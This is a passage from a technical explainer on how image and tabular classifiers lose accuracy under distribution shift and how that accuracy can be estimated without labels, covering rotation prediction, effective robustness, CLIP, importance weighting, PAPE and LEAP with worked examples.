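The real points lay close to a line for CIFAR-10 (r = 0.977) and less close for COCO (r = 0.883). The line therefore accounted for about 95% of the variation (r²) in class accuracy among the CIFAR-10 sets and 78% among the COCO sets. Deng and colleagues suggest that the correlation arises because both heads depend on the same features, so a shift that spoils the features harms both tasks.

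The more important test is on data that nobody made by altering the original images:

| Trained on | New test set | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Caltech | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| COCO | Pascal | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| COCO | ImageNet | 91.0% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | 24.8% | 23.1% |
| MNIST | USPS (postal digits) | 53.1% | 65.5% |

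On the three photo collections, the estimates had a root-mean-square error (an average that gives large errors more weight) of 2.68 points. A fixed guess of 89% for all three would have done equally well because the true accuracies are so close together, though nobody could have known to guess 89% without labels. The estimates also put accuracy slightly higher on ImageNet than on Caltech, when it was really five points lower. The house-number estimate is better evidence for the method, because it correctly showed that accuracy had fallen sharply, to below 25%.

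For CIFAR-10.1, the estimate was 3.7 points too high, which is a large error compared with the drop in accuracy that the user wants to measure. This type of network scored about 94.8% on the original test images, so it lost 6.6 points, but the estimate implied a loss of only 2.9. On USPS the estimate was 12.4 points too low, which might lead someone to discard a classifier that works better than they think.

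Deng and colleagues also tried a simpler method that counts a prediction as correct if its entropy is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the error in estimated accuracy on the three photo collections was 0.4 points, far smaller than the line's. But the same threshold was off by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, where 0.2 worked much better. Without target labels, a user cannot tell which threshold to choose, whereas the line does not require one.

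### Objects with no upright position

Rotation accuracy is not very informative if the object looks the same at every angle. A network can only guess whether a photograph of a plain ball is upside down, however well it recognizes balls. The rotation of an airplane in an empty sky is nearly as hard to judge. Sun and colleagues saw no benefit from adaptation on the airplane frames in their video test. Most of these frames also had black margins on two sides, so a network could narrow the four possible rotations to two from the margins alone.

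Such images can make the accuracy estimate too low or too high. Take the line from the example above and a dataset with 95% rotation accuracy and 90% class accuracy. Suppose the class frequencies change so that balls make up 20% of the images, and the network still classifies 90% of them correctly but predicts their rotation only at chance, 25%. Rotation accuracy falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 25% = 81%, and the estimate falls to 76%, 14 points below the true accuracy, which is still 90%. Black margins would make the estimate too high by keeping rotation accuracy high while the network misclassifies the objects. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails on balls and airplanes, and it would presumably also fail on microscope images of tissue, which has no upright position either.

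### Feature statistics and neighborhood invariance

Two related methods avoid the need for a second head. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, also fitted regressions to altered test sets, 2,000 of digits and 1,000 of photographs, but they described each set by the statistics of the classifier's internal features. Their simpler version uses one number, the Fréchet distance between the training set and the new set:

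FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature vectors of the two sets, and the matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if both sets have the same averages and the same variation.

Accuracy on the altered sets fell quite regularly as this distance grew, but the rule failed on Caltech, where it estimated 79.8% and the true accuracy was 93.4%. Caltech's photographs have plain backgrounds, which makes them very different from COCO's cluttered scenes but also easier to classify. A small neural network that received the averages and a summary of the variation as well as the distance gave a better estimate of 89.4%. Its estimate for USPS, 64.1%, was almost exactly right. Its root-mean-square error was 1.5 points on the two digit sets and 3.0 on the three photo sets, so it had no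 advantage over rotation on photographs. Deng and Zheng assume that their alterations resemble the changes a classifier meets in practice. The regression would still produce an estimate if the new data contained entirely different classes, but that estimate would be wrong.

Neighborhood invariance measures how often a prediction survives small alterations of the input. Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, make ten altered copies of each unlabeled input, classify these and the original, and record the share of the most common answer:

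μ(f, x) = max over classes j of (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(gᵢ(x)) = j]

The gᵢ are the alterations, N is the number of versions, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a network labels 8 of the 11 versions "dog", the score is 8/11, or about 0.73. A dataset's score is the average over its inputs. Randomized smoothing also counts votes among altered copies, but uses the count to prove stability rather than to indicate accuracy.

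Ng and colleagues tested the score on more than 4,600 models for images and text. On datasets similar to CIFAR-10, it ranked about 88% of model pairs correctly by accuracy, compared with 77% for the confidence-threshold method of Garg and colleagues. The score is better at ranking models than at estimating their accuracy. To convert it into an accuracy, the team needed labels for the target data, because they fitted a line to other models whose accuracy on that data they already knew. On ImageNet-A the resulting estimates were still about 30 points off.

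The alterations must also not change the correct label. Mirroring a digit or blanking out part of it often makes it unreadable, and with such alterations the score ranked digit classifiers worse than chance. On data far from the training data, a network may also give the same answer to every input, which results in a perfect score of 1 however often that answer is wrong.

### Using rotation for both purposes

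Rotation prediction can be used to improve a classifier or to estimate its accuracy, and both uses rely on the features that the rotation and class heads share. But test-time training directly lowers the rotation loss, so rotation accuracy may rise more than class accuracy, and a line fitted to the unadapted network would then overestimate class accuracy. Using both would require adapting the network to each of the altered test sets in the same way and fitting a new line.

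Neither use has a general guarantee. The theorem of Sun and colleagues depends on a gradient that nobody can compute without the label, and Gandelsman and colleagues say that their task may not suit every problem or shift. Deng and colleagues observed their linear relation on altered images, and some shifts are bound to break it. Under a concept shift such as swapped cat and dog labels, rotation accuracy and the accuracy estimate would not change, and adapting the network to the images would not help.

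## ImageNet models on naturally shifted photographs

Noise, adversarial training and rotated training images all help classifiers on pictures that researchers have altered themselves. Testing whether they also help on photographs from a new source requires new pictures of the same classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected such a set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating, as closely as they could, the procedure used to collect ImageNet's own test images.

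### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

The team searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied many of the original images, for pictures uploaded in about the same period. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and marked those that showed the named object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original ImageNet images, so the team could choose new images with selection frequencies that matched those of the originals. The resulting dataset, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten for each class.

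Most models lost 11 to 14 points on it. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well (in percent):

accuracy on ImageNetV2 ≈ 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2

Each point of accuracy that models gained on the old test set brought slightly more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of tuning models on the same test images had inflated the old scores, because the newest models would then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have inflated every score by the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new images are slightly harder.

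Small changes in how the team selected images had a large effect on accuracy. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original images with the matched selection frequencies, but 2.1 points higher when the team took the ten candidates per class with the highest selection frequency.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to random variation in the workers' judgments. The original images had already been selected for clarity, but the Flickr candidates had not. A score of seven or eight workers out of ten was therefore more likely to be inflated by chance for a candidate than for an original image, so matching the scores paired clear images with less clear ones. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Correcting for this bias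 left only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 lost points unexplained.

### Effective robustness

A model with high accuracy on ImageNetV2 or a low mCE may simply be better in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) separated robustness from general accuracy by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 78 had ordinary training, 86 used some robustness method and 30 were trained on much more data. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, which people classify about as accurately as the original images.

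Their main measure, effective robustness, is the accuracy a model has on the shifted images beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the trend among models with ordinary training. ResNet-152 scores 78.3% on ImageNet and 67.0% on ImageNetV2. The line above predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, so the model's effective robustness is 0.3 points. Almost any other ImageNet model of similar accuracy would also lose about 11 points. Taori and colleagues fit the trend on a logit scale, ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and also get 0.3.

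The team also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted images when a method is added to a given model, because a method could raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets. A useful method should improve both kinds of robustness.

### Little transfer from synthetic to natural shifts

These are some of the results Taori and colleagues list. DeepAugment makes training images by passing photographs through an image-to-image network while distorting the network's internal values.

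| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 45.6% | +0.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.4% | +0.5 |
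| ResNet-50, noise for randomized smoothing (σ = 0.5) | 64.2% | 39.8% | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 69.8% | 35.0% | +0.5 |
| ResNet-18, worst of ten rotations and shifts | 69.1% | 34.1% | +0.7 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.1 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2% | 53.5% | −0.2 |

Several ordinary ResNet-50s in the collection range from −0.8 to +0.3 points in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so differences of less than about a point mean little. By that standard, none of the robustness methods in the table had a clear effect. DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by only 0.7. Noise training lowered accuracy on clean images by three points, and the trend implies that accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell by about as much.

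Among all models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Recht and colleagues had seen the same with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which lay almost exactly on the ordinary models' line on CIFAR-10.1, their new version of the CIFAR-10 test set.

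Some single corruptions were better predictors. Robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of up to 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.3, no better than a standard ResNet-50. Models that are robust to brightness changes probably share some other advantage that brightness training does not provide.

Extra data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not always work. The network trained on 300 million Google images had no advantage on ImageNetV2. Even the best result in the table, 2.1 points, was less than a fifth of the usual drop.

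### Shifts on which augmentation did help

The strongest counterexample is ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The researchers who introduced it also invented DeepAugment, and they found that this augmentation worked on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues confirmed this. With DeepAugment and AugMix, effective robustness on ImageNet-R was 10.2 points for a ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network. An adversarially trained network with added denoising layers reached 22.7 points, and its accuracy on the renditions was 5.7 points higher than without these measures. Among models with augmentation and similar methods, robustness to corruptions correlated at 0.76 with robustness on ImageNet-R.

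Augmentation also helped on one set of video frames from YouTube. Training on JPEG-compressed images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy there by 6.3 points, and training on images with Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. This may be because online video is heavily compressed.

Adversarial training was less useful on video. In a stricter test, a prediction counts as correct only if the network also gets up to 20 similar neighboring frames right. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate in this test on the two collections than an ordinary ResNet-50. Their answers changed less from frame to frame, but they started from a lower accuracy.

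Synthetic robustness sometimes transfers, and Taori and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The gains seem to depend on how closely the training alterations resemble the new images. DeepAugment changes an object's texture, as paintings and sculptures do. It gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. Developers have good reason to use DeepAugment if they expect drawings, but they cannot count on a benefit if they know only that the photographs will come from somewhere else.

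### Accuracy on the line

The trend that defines effective robustness is a finding in its own right. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their source and target accuracy on many shifts. The points lay close to a line after a probit transformation, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the same inverse normal function that randomized smoothing uses:

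Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ u × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + v

The linear fit had an R² of 0.996 (1 is perfect) for ImageNetV2, 0.990 for fog on CIFAR-10 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbors, lay on the same line for a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set. Longer training, different settings or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

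Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty). If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy on any test set is then a linear function of skill, so accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, every classifier loses the same amount on that scale. A loss of 0.35 lowers 82.9% to 72.6%, 78.3% to 66.7% and 56.5% to 42.6%. The measured accuracies on ImageNetV2 were 72.2%, 67.0% and 44.0%, so the same loss roughly accounts for the drops of very different models.

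This model assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers, which is not true for every shift. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44. A second model from Miller and colleagues helps explain this. It treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of points and predicts a line if the shift stretches the cloud by the same factor in all directions. Images vary much more in some directions than in others, but ordinary pixel noise adds the same amount of variation in every direction, which changes the cloud's shape. When they used noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

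The linear relation also weakens on some natural shifts. On pictures from wildlife cameras at new locations, R² was 0.54 for networks trained from scratch, and on tissue slides from a new hospital there was no clear linear relation. On ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, the line bends sharply. Models below ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy do little better than chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relation can even reverse, because wrong labels combined with irrelevant input features can make models with higher source accuracy do worse on the target.

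Where target accuracy is linearly related to source accuracy, a model's source accuracy can be used to estimate its target accuracy. Fitting the line requires testing several models on labeled target data, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids the need for target labels by measuring how often networks' predictions agree.

### What CLIP changed

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP became the first widely known model to score far above the line. It learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. ImageNet models typically lose 12 points on ImageNetV2, but CLIP models lose about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022).

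One of the smaller CLIP models scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2. The line from Recht and colleagues predicts 1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2 = 50.2%, so the model's effective robustness is 5.8 points, nearly three times the best value in the table above. An ordinary ResNet-50 is still more accurate on ImageNetV2, at roughly 63.5%. CLIP's robustness advantage is much larger on images that look less like ImageNet, such as sketches.

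CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways, and Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness:

- Size of the training set: earlier experiments had trained on random parts of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of the images. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness did not change.
- Captions in training: the team recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. Networks trained on the captions and networks trained on class labels followed about the same trend.
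- The contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart: other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness.
- The wording of the class descriptions at test time: more than a hundred variations produced no real gain.
- The choice of training images: this made a large difference.

The evidence for the last cause came from an experiment with 15 million Flickr images. Researchers trained a network on the images alone, then trained it to classify using the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. Its effective robustness was similar, even though it used no language model. The captions seem to matter mainly because they make it easy to collect varied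 images. These networks were far less accurate than the original CLIP, so the experiments are weaker evidence about the largest models.

### Variety or overlap?

A web-scale training set may contain the test images or images very similar to them. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them.

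To measure how much CLIP's accuracy on sketches depends on similar training images, researchers trained CLIP models on about 200 million web images plus ImageNet. For each sketch in the test set, they removed every training image that resembled it more than the closest ImageNet image did, 8.3 million images in all, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so CLIP's advantage shrank from about 36 points to 31. On ImageNet-R, similar pruning lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

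Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the pruned collection still contained many sketches. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar dog sketches and left sketches of cats and cars. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they did not test CLIP on an unfamiliar style, because nobody can clearly define which images in a web collection count as sketches. It remains open whether CLIP could recognize a sketched dog after seeing only photographs of dogs and sketches of other things.

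The amount of training data is an unlikely explanation. The same team selected 100 million images that resembled six common test sets, and a model trained on these did about as well as one trained on twice as many, so images unlike the tests added almost nothing. Together with the results of Fang and colleagues, this suggests that varied data help largely because they cover more of the kinds of images the model will be used on. ImageNet-Sketch is a severe shift for a network trained only on photographs, but a mild one for CLIP. A new kind of medical scan that is rare on the web could still be a severe shift for both.

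### Current vision-language models

CLIP's robustness to natural shifts does not extend to all synthetic ones. Huang and colleagues found that, before any adaptation, its accuracy on ImageNet-C was less than half its accuracy on natural shifts. Gupta and Passerone still list dataset shift among the weaknesses of large pretrained vision models in their 2025 survey.

Robustness has also become harder to measure. Effective robustness compares accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, but most developers of vision-language models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell which images are unfamiliar. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for objects that a model is likely to have learned poorly, namely those that have little to do with the main subject of a picture or that appear in an unusual form.

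The search for atypical examples of common objects used several CLIP-like models to score how well each image matched the names of objects in it. Cases that all the models handled poorly went into a hard set, and cases on which they disagreed went into an easier one, after human review. The benchmark has about 18,000 hard and 22,000 easier yes-or-no items, with further questions that test counting and reasoning. Ten current vision-language models did notably worse on these objects than on typical ones, even though the categories are common.

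The OODBench results are good evidence that current models still miss everyday objects in unusual settings. They are weaker evidence of how often users would see such failures, because the selection favored cases that were hard for CLIP-like models. Many vision-language models use a CLIP-like network to process images, so they may fail on the same cases. ImageNet-A was similarly selected to be hard for a ResNet-50, and somewhat better networks soon did much better on it. Scores on OODBench could rise just as quickly without a comparable improvement on the photographs that users take.

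## Estimating accuracy on census records when only the inputs shift

Test sets such as ImageNetV2 show how much accuracy models lose under one particular shift, but people had to label thousands of new images to build them. Someone running a classifier in practice often has new inputs but no labels. Whether they can estimate accuracy from those inputs depends on what else they know about the shift.

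### Why unlabeled inputs are not enough

Suppose the operator knows exactly the source distribution p(x, y) and how often each input occurs in the target. Garg and colleagues prove that even then, a method can estimate accuracy for every classifier only if this information uniquely determines q(y | x), the label probabilities on the target.

One direction of the proof is easy. If only one set of label probabilities fits what the operator knows, anyone can use it to calculate the classifier's accuracy. For the other direction, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two different sets of label probabilities, V and W, both fit. A classifier that answers 0 wherever V makes class 1 more likely than W does, and 1 wherever V makes it less likely, will make more errors if V is true than if W is true. The source data and the unlabeled inputs are the same in both cases, so no method can determine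 which error rate is right. This classifier was constructed for the proof, and another may happen to be equally accurate under V and W, so knowing something about the classifier can sometimes make up for not knowing the shift.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bell curves, and this version adds numbers to make the example easier to follow. Each input is a single measurement, with a mean of 0 in class 0 and 2 in class 1, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. Class 0 makes up 80% of the source data. A classifier that predicts class 1 for every measurement above 1 is right 84% of the time on that data. The target measurements follow a 40/60 mixture of the same two curves.

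The same unlabeled measurements could result from label shift or covariate shift. If this is label shift, class 0 now makes up 40% of cases. The classifier gets 84% of each class right, so its accuracy is still 84%. If it is covariate shift, the label probabilities for each measurement haven't changed. The classifier gets most measurements slightly above 1 wrong because they still belong mostly to class 0. These measurements have become more common, so accuracy falls to 78%.

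Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier. This claim is slightly too strong, because their proof contains a sign error. The rates are equal if both classes are equally common in the source and the classifier's boundary lies midway between the means. The impossibility result still holds, since one classifier with different rates is enough to prove it.

Concept shift is just as hard to detect without labels. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of group A and 60% of group B, and the population changes from 80% A and 20% B to 40% A and 60% B. Its accuracy falls from 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. If some true labels in group B also change, so that the classifier is right on only 40% of that group, its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. The unlabeled records are the same in both cases, so they can't reveal that an estimate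 of 0.72 is now 12 points too high.

### Importance weighting

The estimate of 0.72 required only the new group sizes and the old accuracies. Importance weighting extends this calculation to inputs that do not come in neat groups. Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed it in 2000 for training models under covariate shift, and it also works for estimating accuracy. Each labeled source example gets a weight equal to the ratio of its target frequency to its source frequency:

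w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

target accuracy = average over the source of w(x) × 1[the classifier is right on x]

The weights turn source frequencies into target frequencies, and the labels remain valid because covariate shift leaves p(y | x) unchanged. In the example, members of group A get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and members of group B a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. Of 100 labeled source records, the classifier correctly classifies 72 of the 80 from A and 12 of the 20 from B. The estimated target accuracy is (0.5 × 72 + 3 × 12)/100 = 0.72.

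Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for real records, which may have dozens of columns. The usual solution is to train a second classifier to distinguish source records from target records. If h(x) is its probability that x comes from the target, and there are n source and m target records, then

w(x) ≈ (n/m) × h(x) / (1 − h(x))

If both datasets had equally many records, a good second classifier would give members of group B a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to the weight of 3.

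*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that importance weighting can be unstable with limited data. If one of 1,000 source records has a weight of 100, the estimate changes by ten percentage points depending on whether the classifier got that record right. Raising all weights to a power below 1 reduces this instability but leaves part of the shift uncorrected, and the best power depends on unknown properties of the data. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theory assumes that the weights have an upper limit or that their exact values are known.

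### PAPE: recalibrating confidence for the new data

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use the same weights in a different way. Their method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation or PAPE, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It is meant for two-class models that work on tables of data and output a score for the positive class. The steps are:

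1. Collect labeled source records that the model was not trained on, along with unlabeled target records.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and calculate a weight for each labeled record.
3. Fit a function that converts the model's score into the probability that the record is positive, counting each labeled record according to its weight.
4. Apply this function to the model's scores on the target records.
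5. Add up the resulting probabilities to get an expected confusion matrix, the table of right and wrong answers for each class.

The third step corrects the calibration for the target. Suppose the model predicts "positive" for everyone in groups A and B with a score of 0.84. This score is well calibrated on the source, where 84% of people are positive. With weights of 0.5 for A and 3 for B, the fitted function converts 0.84 into 0.72, which matches the share of people in the target who are positive.

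For the last step, take four target records with recalibrated probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, where the model predicted "positive" for the first two and "negative" for the others. The expected number of true positives is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, which leaves 0.4 false positives. The expected number of false negatives is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which leaves 1.4 true negatives. The estimated accuracy is (1.6 + 1.4)/4 = 75%. The same table gives an estimate of F1, a score that ignores true negatives and is therefore popular when positives are rare:

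F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 3.2 / 4.2 = 0.76

Here TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. The model's predictions do not change, because PAPE uses the recalibrated probabilities only for the estimate.

CBPE, an earlier method from the same group, does the same without the weights, so it is reliable only if calibration on the source carries over to the target. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) proved in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that when calibration does carry over, average confidence is an unbiased estimate that converges on the true accuracy.

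Białek and colleagues also prove that the error of PAPE's accuracy estimate is at most the average calibration gap that remains on the target. If the recalibrated probabilities are off by three points on average, the accuracy estimate is off by at most three points. The theorem does not cover F1, and users cannot compute the bound without target labels, because they need those labels to measure the remaining gap.

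### The test on US census data

For their main test, Białek and colleagues used five prediction tasks, such as income and employment, in each of the 50 US states. They trained five common types of model on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on labeled data from 2016, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. They dropped small datasets and models that did worse than chance, which left 959 combinations of dataset and model, with 36,557 batches.

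The table gives the average error of each estimate in standard errors. One standard error is the typical chance variation of the score between batches of this size, or about 0.9 percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 2.10 | – | – |
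| Average Thresholded Confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of Confidence | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Reverse testing trains a new model on the old model's predictions for the target data and tests it on labeled source data. Difference of Confidence predicts the change in accuracy from the change in average confidence. Several of these competing methods were designed to estimate only accuracy, so Białek and colleagues had to adapt them for the other two scores.

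PAPE was best on all three scores, but its lead over importance weighting was small. For accuracy, the lead was 0.07 standard errors, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point for a model that is 80% accurate. There was little room for improvement, since accuracy varies from batch to batch and assuming no change would be off by about 0.8 standard errors even for a perfectly stable model. PAPE's lead was clearer for F1 and for batches on which performance had changed a lot. When the change was within two standard errors, assuming no change was accurate enough.

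Three of the four people who developed PAPE work at NannyML, which sells model monitoring, and NannyML's *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE)* documents the method as part of its Cloud product. These three therefore have a commercial interest in the result, though the reported lead is small and does not look exaggerated.

PAPE also had the lowest average error in estimating accuracy across eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark whose shifts need not be covariate shifts. Its error was 1.52 standard errors, compared with 1.59 for importance weighting and 2.11 for assuming no change. However, the estimators were fitted on labeled data that included records from the shifted populations. The task would be harder for an operator who has no labels from those populations.

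Weighted recalibration does not always help. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) tested calibration methods on classifiers that moved between film reviews and business reviews. Two methods built for covariate shift, one of which uses the same kind of weights as PAPE, did no better on average than Platt scaling, a standard method fitted on source data without weights. They beat it when the classifier moved from business reviews to film reviews, where Platt scaling did worst. Moreo did not test PAPE itself, and text is harder for it than census tables because the weights are harder to estimate when there are more input variables.

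### When PAPE's conditions fail

PAPE requires no concept shift and target inputs that stay within the range of the source inputs. If group B's labels change as in the example above, PAPE will still estimate an accuracy of about 0.72 when the true figure is 0.60, and the error can't be detected from the unlabeled data.

The range condition is easier to check. If the labeled records cover people aged 18 to 60 and the new data include 75-year-olds, computing their weight would require dividing by zero, and there are no labeled records of that age to give more weight to. An operator can look for such records before trusting the estimate. Some new values may be harmless, since Garg and colleagues show that importance weighting needs only a summary of the input that contains everything relevant to the label. If a new form number has no bearing on income, the operator can leave that column out.

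Faulty software can also break the first condition, even if people behave as before. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. In one simulation, customers used the service less. In another, a failed link between two database tables set the recorded activity of a random half of customers to zero. Recorded activity falls in both simulations, but many of the customers with a false zero are active and unlikely to cancel. The failed link therefore changes the probability of cancelling given the recorded activity, which is a concept shift for the model.

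The team compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches each new record to an old one and keeps the old label. These are the average errors in the estimated F1, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
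| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting estimated accuracy almost perfectly under the real change in behavior, but it did worse than no correction when the records failed. Leest and colleagues propose using the system's logs to identify which records failed, damaging the old labeled data in the same way, and then correcting for any change in the population. In their experiments, treating the two causes separately generally improved the estimates. The method works only for faults that the logs record.

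### Label shift and LEAP

Whether covariate shift or label shift is the better assumption depends partly on whether the inputs cause the label or result from it. *LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) compares two ways of predicting a disease. A model that uses possible causes of the disease, such as age and smoking, is more likely to face covariate shift, while a model that uses symptoms, which are effects of the disease, is more likely to face label shift.

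Under label shift, the importance weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y) depends only on the class, so there is just one number to estimate per class. Accuracy can change even though the error rates within each class do not, as *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) points out.

LEAP, short for "linear equations for classifier accuracy prediction", uses these facts to calculate the target confusion matrix. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in labeled source data, and flags 55% of a new group. If s is the share of sick people in the new group, then

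0.55 = 0.9 s + 0.2 (1 − s)

so s = 0.5. This is the estimate of class frequencies that Lipton and colleagues analyzed, which Moreo traces back to earlier work on estimating how common each class is. The whole table follows from it. True positives make up 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the group, false negatives 5%, false positives 10% and true negatives 40%. Accuracy is 85% and F1 is 0.86. If only 20% of people in the source were sick, accuracy there was 82%, so the classifier has become slightly more accurate without any change to the model.

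With n classes, the table has n² unknown entries, but Volpi and colleagues list (n + 1)² equations that the entries should satisfy. Some of these equations are redundant, and because of sampling error, real data rarely satisfy all of them exactly. The O-LEAP version therefore finds the table that comes closest to satisfying them all. It also replaces the simple estimate of class frequencies, which only counts how many cases the classifier assigns to each class, with a better one, KDEy, which uses the full distribution of predicted probabilities.

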